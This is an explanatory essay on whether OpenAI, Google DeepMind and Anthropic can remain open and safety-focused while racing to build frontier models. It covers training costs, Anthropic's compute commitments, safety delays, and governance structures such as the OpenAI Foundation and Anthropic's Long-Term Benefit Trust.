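# Whether AI labs can stay open and safety-focused while competing to build frontier models

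## Frontier models, openness, safety focus and the three labs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three leading developers, all say they intend to build these models safely, and OpenAI also promised at its founding to share its research. Competition makes both harder. A lab that publishes its methods helps its rivals, who benefit from the work without paying for it (economists call this a spillover). A lab that delays a model for more safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Each of the three also needs billions of dollars to keep competing. Anthropic alone has more than $500 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

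People in the industry disagree about whether safety conflicts with innovation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that many labs train on, said "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety," according to NDTV Profit's *'Incredible Benefits' To 'Real Risks'* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have been less sure. They agreed in September 2026 that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They need each other's agreement because a lab that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage.

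### How a lab makes a frontier model

A model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the lab has the model predict each next fragment of huge quantities of text, and a training program adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, study or run models. More compute has reliably produced better models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on Anthropic's strategy, attributes most of the improvement between two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, to the use of about 250 times as much compute.

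In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a piece of software, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers do not fully control what else the model learns. Anthropic wrote that some of the training after the first stage probably has "surprising unintended consequences".

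Staff and outside evaluators test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, whether it behaves as its makers intended, and whether its safeguards hold. The lab compares the results with its safety framework, a written policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. It usually also publishes a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, called a system card (Google calls it a model card).

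Finally, the lab serves the model to customers, and every answer uses compute too. This takes up chips that the lab could otherwise use for research compute, the part that goes to experiments and training. Safety researchers compete with everyone else for a share of that compute. Testing comes at an awkward time, after the lab has paid for most of the training but before the model has earned anything, so the cost of each extra week of checks is easy to calculate.

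### Methods, weights and safety findings

People who call a lab "open" can mean different things. Method openness means publishing the architecture, data, training procedure and code used to build a model. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, whether or not its data and methods are public. Safety disclosure means publishing what the lab knows about a model's dangers, tests, safeguards and incidents.

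A lab can be open about one part of its work without being open about the rest. It can release a model's weights without disclosing the training data, or describe an architecture in detail and never release the weights. Anthropic in 2023 was a fairly clear example of a lab that shared safety research but not methods. It said it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up that progress. That may well have been the real reason, but withholding such work also protects a commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart from what goes unpublished.

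The practices differ in what they give a rival. Publishing methods shares know-how, while releasing open weights shares the finished product, which the lab cannot recall if someone removes the safeguards. Safety disclosure mostly risks embarrassing the lab, but some safety techniques also make better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using scores based on people's preferences. Anthropic acknowledged a running argument over whether this "really" was safety research, given that it also generates economic value, and answered that it was. Publishing such a technique helps other labs make their models both safer and more marketable.

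Openness and safety can conflict even without commercial pressure. A lab might have honest safety reasons to withhold a method or a model's weights. It is much harder to think of a safety reason to withhold most test results, except for details that would help an attacker.

### Observable signs of a safety focus

A company's statements about its own intentions are weak evidence. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). That purpose is to develop advanced AI for humanity's benefit, and the company tells investors in the same document that it cannot assure them it will succeed. Lawyers put such disclaimers in every prospectus, but this one still shows how little the stated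 purpose binds anyone.

It is more useful to look at what labs do, starting with how much research compute and how many staff they give to safety work. These figures need careful reading because labs define safety broadly. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic lists security against theft of its models, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure that the models do not cause harm on their own) and policy work. A company would pay to protect its most valuable asset from theft whatever it thought about catastrophe, so how the resources are divided is more informative than a large total.

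Another sign is which tests a model undergoes, who runs them, and whether the testing finishes before or after the model is released.

Safety work can also delay releases. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class, which are strong at hacking, in February but did not make them generally available until June, when better safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. He estimated that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though this is the company's own account. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reprints the statement, the blogger thezvi accepts that this and the other decisions Amodei listed involved sacrifices, but suspects that Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

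The last sign is whether a lab keeps its promises when doing so hurts it. The clearest example is Anthropic's pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready, which it has since withdrawn. Amodei made a newer promise on the day the company's shares began trading, saying that it would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That promise is hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

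### OpenAI

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its announced goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", and it would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk, Altman and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion in total, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. They founded OpenAI because human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, nobody could say when it would come, and they wanted a leading institution ready that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They also saw limits to sharing. They wanted AI spread as widely "as is possible safely", as quoted in both *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's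 *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version on OpenAI's site today has only "as possible".

OpenAI's original funding plan lasted a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It created an arm that could take investors' money to pay for this. OpenAI also said in the announcement that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even at the cost of its investors' returns, to avoid a race "which would make it hard to prioritize safety". It had recognised this problem early, but at the same time it took on a kind of funding that makes the problem worse.

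### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders launched DeepMind in 2010, when, as he later recalled, many people thought general AI was decades away. Google bought the company in 2014 for $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. Having a rich parent company means DeepMind doesn't have to look for outside investors, but it also ties the lab to Google's business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

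Hassabis's note to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, justifies the work almost entirely by its benefits, such as solving humanity's biggest challenges and improving billions of lives. He promised to build "safely and responsibly" and, in the next sentence, called for "greater speed". He did not discuss what might go wrong. But by September 2026, DeepMind's head had joined Amodei in calling for a slowdown, The Straits Times reported.

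### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Amodei and Altman. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Its 2021 papers, quoted by Willison (2026), gave that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current version refers to humanity's "long-term benefit", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

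The founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, after a sale and private placement that brought in more than $100 billion, WGCU reported. In the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic again explained why it builds something it considers dangerous. As Business Today (2026) summarised it, the company argues that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to less cautious ones.

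### Must a careful lab be at the frontier?

Much of Anthropic's case for building frontier models is about research. The company argued in 2023 that the worst problems may appear only in models near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, nobody can gather convincing evidence of it without having one to study. Renting access to someone else's model would not be enough, because researchers need a model in-house to look inside it and retrain it.

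Amodei puts more weight on influence. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company that succeeds while behaving responsibly raises the standard for everyone else. In the reply that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. He also pointed to Anthropic's part in passing SB 53, a Californian AI law, when AI regulation was unpopular.

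Critics reply that a safety-minded lab at the frontier still adds to the race, because it bids for the same chips and gives its rivals another reason to hurry. They also say that if the race was inevitable by 2021, some of the people now citing its inevitability had helped to make it so. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size and data, and led the effort to train GPT-3. The advocate Nathan Calvin has made a more recent version of the charge, citing, among other things, Anthropic's in-house chip team, its enormous compute deals and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered, in thezvi's summary, that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. Ten days after that call, the company released what it described as its most powerful model yet.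 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

Anthropic anticipated this objection in its 2023 essay. It said that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it called this a balancing act.

The research argument seems the strongest part of the case, but it only gives Anthropic a reason to have a frontier model, not yet a reason to sell one. For a while Anthropic had a model without selling it. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. The reason to sell a model is mostly to pay for the next one. The claim about influence can at least be checked by looking at whether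 rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices or only its products.

The inevitability claim, that the race would go on at the same speed without Anthropic, is the hardest part to assess because nobody can rerun the last five years without the company. The claim was plausible in 2021, when Anthropic was a small newcomer. It looks weaker now that Anthropic is a trillion-dollar company near the front, because the other labs are racing partly against it.

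### What coexistence and failure would look like

Coexistence would mean that a lab keeps raising the money it needs and stays among the makers of the most capable models while accepting some disadvantages for the sake of openness and safety. It would publish test results and incidents that make it look bad, maintain safety work's share of research compute and staff as it grew, and finish tests before release. At least some of its delays and promises would hold even when a rival stood to gain from them. Openness about methods has to be judged separately, because a lab can have safety reasons for keeping a method secret. A lab that stops publishing its methods fails the standard OpenAI set in 2015, but that alone doesn't show it has stopped caring about safety.

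A lab can fail by giving up these practices to stay in the leading group, or by keeping them and falling behind. On Anthropic's own theory, a lab that fell behind would lose most of its influence. Other failures are harder to spot, such as rewriting a commitment shortly before it would have applied, or keeping only the practices that require no sacrifice. Delaying a model that was ready to sell, and losing customers to a competitor, is therefore much stronger evidence of commitment than delaying one that the lab lacked the chips to serve widely anyway.

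## What it costs to compete: computing power and staff

### The price of one training run

The cost of training a model depends mostly on how many arithmetic operations the training takes. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model reads text in fragments called tokens, and for each token the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The total is therefore roughly

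training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 2 trillion parameters and 42 trillion tokens of training text would need about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.)

The next step is to convert operations into chip time. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so engineers multiply the paper speed by a utilisation rate, here 40%. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

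5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours

350 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $700 million

A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need nearly five months to finish the run.

The $2 price is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic probably paid about $1.95 per H100-hour in 2024, or the equivalent on other chips, with a plausible range of $1.51 to $2.52. Prices have since risen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) mentions an increase of about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would raise the cost in the example to about $900 million. A drop in utilisation from 40% to 30% would raise it by about as much. An outsider who knew the exact number of operations could still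 misjudge the cost by a couple of hundred million dollars.

### Why the final run is only part of the bill

The formula gives the price of one successful training run. Before that run, a lab tries out architectures, data mixtures and settings on smaller models, and some of its larger runs fail. Afterward, it pays for reinforcement learning, testing and serving customers. When a lab announces a surprisingly low training cost, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, the figure usually leaves out all these other costs.

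Epoch AI uses a reported figure of $6.8 billion for OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2024. In 2025 the company divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 research had the larger share. Most of that 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. These statements imply that OpenAI spent at least $3.4 billion on research compute in 2024, including at least $1.7 billion on something other than the final runs. The true amounts are probably higher, since both shares could be well over half.

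Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, enough to pay for the $700 million run eight times. Some of that money covered staff throughout the company using Claude for their own work, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among these uses.

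Outsiders know less about the size of each lab's total supply. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalent chips, cover both research and serving customers:

| Lab | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

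At the same utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet would have finished the example run in a little over eight days. No lab would devote its whole fleet to one run, but the comparison shows how much compute the leading labs have for other work.

The estimates aren't equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of its data centres, and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives nearly the same answer. The figure for Anthropic rests largely on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year, or a mistake in the memo could explain the gap. DeepMind's computing power is hard to estimate because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab and the rest of the company.

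### From millions to billions

The best-known study of how training costs have grown is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* by Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024). They estimated the cost of each model by adding the electricity to a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of the chips' working life the training used. By this measure, the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had cost about $40 million. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. On this trend, one of the largest runs in 2026 would cost about $550 million, close to the figure in the worked example.

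Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including the researchers' pay and shares. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost, and energy for only 2% to 6%. The models date from 2020 to 2023, when a developer could still build a frontier model for a few tens of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Compute accounted for $7.33 billion, about three times as much as in 2024. The remaining $5.3 billion covered salaries, marketing and everything else, so staff made up at most 42% of expenses and probably much less. The comparison with Cottier and colleagues is rough because a company's expenses include serving customers as well as developing models.

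OpenAI is bigger still. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in each of the last two years, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. For the longer term, Geo News' *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions* (2025) mentions OpenAI deals for about 26 gigawatts that may cost more than $1 trillion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, industry executives' rule of thumb, the total would be $1.3 trillion. OpenAI may not pay all of that itself, since it expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure project, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

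DeepMind's spending is not reported separately from its parent's. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly five million H100s. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. DeepMind therefore has to compete for chips with parts of Google that already make money. Google and the other large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year.

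This growth can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's supply tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a simple case where the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at those relative speeds. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry built chips and data centres, and sustaining a fourfold annual increase would require more than doubling worldwide capital spending every year. Until then, a lab that grows more slowly than its rivals falls behind even if its budget rises every year.

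### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's future compute commitments range from about $450 billion to $900 billion, partly because Anthropic at first left the relevant table in its prospectus blank. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the table was blank in the confidential drafts and the first public version of 26 October 2026, and the company filled it in only on 2 November. Until then, journalists had to add up the contracts themselves, and they didn't all include the same ones.

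The lowest figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. It covers only cloud agreements and excludes at least $160 billion in leases on Google-designed chips, arranged through the chip company Broadcom. Reuters counted $518 billion with six partners, in a report carried by CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The amounts listed for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and AMD add up to that total, so it includes the Broadcom leases but leaves out about $86 billion in contracts with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. The Straits Times' "more than $500 billion" appears to be the same count.

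Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, combines $417 billion of agreements with $125 billion to $150 billion of further chip capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, written for The New York Times, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reached the figure of about $800 billion by adding up every contract named in the October prospectus. Tom's Hardware shows its calculation, which totals $782 billion to $807 billion. That total mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates, and it also includes the chips expected from 2028.

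The company's own total is higher than any of these, probably because it includes contracts that the prospectus mentions but doesn't describe. The total was $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It counts purchase commitments and leases running as far as 2045, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which seem to cover the chips for 2028 onwards.

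Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895 billion it has committed to data centers. About $213.8 billion depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is firm. About $447.5 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030, a figure unrelated to the Wall Street Journal's $450 billion.

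The main contracts, as Tom's Hardware lists them from the October filing, differ a lot in how easily Anthropic could leave:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
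| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

The contracts are this long because other companies are borrowing money to build what Anthropic will use. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders are more willing to fund a data centre if a tenant has already promised years of rent. Anthropic itself spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of its power and data centre arrangements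 last 20 years, four times as long as its Broadcom chip leases. These commit Anthropic into the 2040s, though nobody can predict with much confidence what AI models will look like in 2028.

### Why a few hundred researchers can ask for so much

In 2025 the competition for researchers became nearly as intense as the competition for chips. Altman said in June of that year that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in how those offers looked, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a small number of senior roles attracted such packages. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to top researchers by hand and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute" along with the money.

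Offers like these seem less absurd when compared with a lab's compute bill instead of an ordinary engineer's salary. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in six months. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 2% less compute would have saved it almost $120 million in that time. Choosing the right large run to start, or noticing early that one is going wrong, could be worth as much. Paying $100 million for someone who makes such decisions well is therefore good value, provided that the lab can tell in advance who that is.

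Very few job candidates have a track record that would help a lab judge whether they can do frontier work. Some problems appear only on clusters of 100,000 chips, which only a handful of companies can provide, so most people with experience of these problems already work for a competitor. Secrecy raises their pay further, because hiring someone who worked on an unpublished method is one of the few ways to learn it.

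Most employees are not in this market. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September 2026, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi collected. Its compute bill for the first half of the year was about $1.7 million per employee. AI may also be changing which skills are scarce. In September Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to figures from the filing in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That could reduce demand for programmers and make the people who choose experiments more valuable, though it is too early to see this in pay.

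Company shares help keep these people from leaving. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, and employees hold shares too. A researcher who owns a lot of stock has a personal reason to want the next model released on time, whatever they think about the risks.

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model does

Anthropic can hold back a model for safety testing, but its payments for computing power continue in the meantime. Its contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion, and the company must pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Its agreement with Google has a similar clause.

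Anthropic has $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, these commitments alone would exceed its revenue, leaving nothing to pay staff. Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue that quarter. To keep that share from rising, it would need about $122 billion of revenue in the year the commitments fall due. Its lenders and shareholders expect growth on that scale, which depends on customers preferring the next Claude to competing products from OpenAI and Google.

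Anthropic could survive a delay, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the money from its listing. While computing is scarce, a lab that pauses a training run can also use the chips to serve customers, or buy less short-term compute. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it has, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Holding back a finished model is harder to make up for, because the lab has to keep selling the older one in the meantime.

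The commitments would hurt most if demand weakened. Anthropic would then have idle chips, payments it couldn't reduce and a strong reason to release something new quickly. Some of its financing would also become more expensive. It can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, normally at 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if it misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If a safety delay reduced sales enough, it could in principle trigger the higher rate. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI contract at short notice, but that contract is a fairly small part of the total.

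DeepMind is in an easier position because Google owns most of the chips DeepMind uses and has other work for them. If DeepMind stopped a training run for a month, Google could probably rent much of that capacity to cloud customers, and Anthropic would be among the most likely to rent it.

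## Who pays for the models and what control they receive

Selling part of a company normally means giving the buyers some control over it. A lab that wants to put safety ahead of profit therefore needs investors who will supply billions of dollars and let someone else decide to accept lower returns. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to arrange this by giving power to people the investors did not choose. Google DeepMind's parent company funds it and has kept control. The practical test of control at each lab is who could order an expensive delay and who could overrule that person.

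### OpenAI's non-profit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI had no shareholders when it started in 2015, and its directors chose their own successors, so nobody could vote them out for giving up revenue. But by OpenAI's later count, donors gave only about $130 million of the $1 billion they had announced, less than a fifth of the cost of a $700 million training run.

The company that OpenAI created in 2019 was a compromise. Investors could buy stakes in it, but OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap was generous, and the more important protection was that the non-profit's directors controlled the company and had no duty to make money for its investors. OpenAI even advised investors, in the company's operating agreement, to think of their stake in the spirit of a donation.

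Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it received a share of the profits and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and it became the lab's cloud provider. Microsoft paid for most of OpenAI's computing, but it had no seat on the board and no formal power to stop the directors from holding back a model.

### The board crisis of November 2023

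The directors used their power on 17 November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman and said he had lost their confidence. Their reasons are still somewhat unclear. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that safety was apparently part of the reason. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that former board members have also testified that Altman misled them.

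No investor had the legal power to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman. But about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which already ran the lab's computers and could have let them continue their work there. Microsoft and other investors also pressed the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that many of the staff held valuable shares in OpenAI, which investors considered worth more than $80 billion. Altman was back within five days, and all but one of the other directors left the board.

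The crisis showed that legal control over a lab gives a board little power if the researchers can leave together and a rich partner will hire them. It is less clear that employees put money ahead of safety. The directors hadn't ordered a delay. They had removed a popular chief executive with little public explanation, and some employees may have objected to that more than to any risk to their shares. A board that held back one model and published its reasons might have kept more of its staff.

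Fried and Reiter compare the crisis with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, then gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling there permanently. Critics of such arrangements usually worry that directors charged with protecting a mission will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter warn that they may also go too far, harming both the investors and the mission.

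They believe this happened at OpenAI, because several of the researchers who reportedly cared most about safety later left. Jan Leike, who left for Anthropic in May 2024, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The argument is plausible, but some of these people might have left anyway, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted.

### OpenAI after October 2025

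OpenAI dropped the profit cap in October 2025 and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints every director of the company, so its power doesn't depend on the size of its stake. Its Safety and Security Committee can also block any of the company's actions "relating to safety and security", and on those matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, according to Fried and Reiter.

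This is the strongest formal safety veto at any of the three labs. But the foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so in practice mostly the same people sit on both boards. At the time of the restructuring, the exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a delay that hurt the company would leave the foundation with less to give away.

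Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon, since Altman selected the current board. An agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who regulate the non-profit, requires the foundation to focus on safety and security. Fried therefore thinks it matters little that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. He is more worried that OpenAI will ask the two states to relax the agreement if it makes the company's shares hard to sell.

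OpenAI has not yet listed on the stock market. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). By mid-September it had filed paperwork for a listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. On 12 September Altman said that it would not list in 2026, because "everything happening with safety" made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Safety may not have been the real reason for the delay, since OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, as Hindustan Times also reported. In November Altman promised only that OpenAI would list "at some point".

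### Google DeepMind and its parent

DeepMind relies on the profits of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earned about $100 billion in 2024. This support was especially useful when DeepMind had little to sell. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its British accounts, and its parent waived a debt of £1.1 billion that year.

DeepMind's founders were uneasy about what this support would mean. When they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to create an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. The founders spent years negotiating for more independence. They considered a legal structure like those used by non-profits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. The 2023 merger with Google Brain made the lab responsible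 for the models behind Google's products, so separating it from Google would now be much harder.

Demis Hassabis can presumably delay a model himself, and DeepMind has internal councils that review safety. But he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could overrule him, and the councils' members work for the same company. DeepMind has no body like the OpenAI Foundation's committee or Anthropic's trust, which could at least formally resist their companies' chief executives.

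Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a small part of Alphabet's stock but slightly more than half of the votes, so outside shareholders couldn't easily force the company to release a model or to delay one. Alphabet can therefore delay a release and protect its managers from impatient shareholders. Whether it would do so for safety depends on a few people who have made no binding promise to.

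### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, wanted a mission that investors could not easily override. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It started with one seat out of five and can now elect and remove a majority of the board.

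The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or tell him to hold back a model. Trustees who thought the company was being reckless would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule Amodei or replace him. That process could work in a long disagreement about strategy, but it would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week.

After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen there. But TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic, although she considered stability one of the design's main aims.

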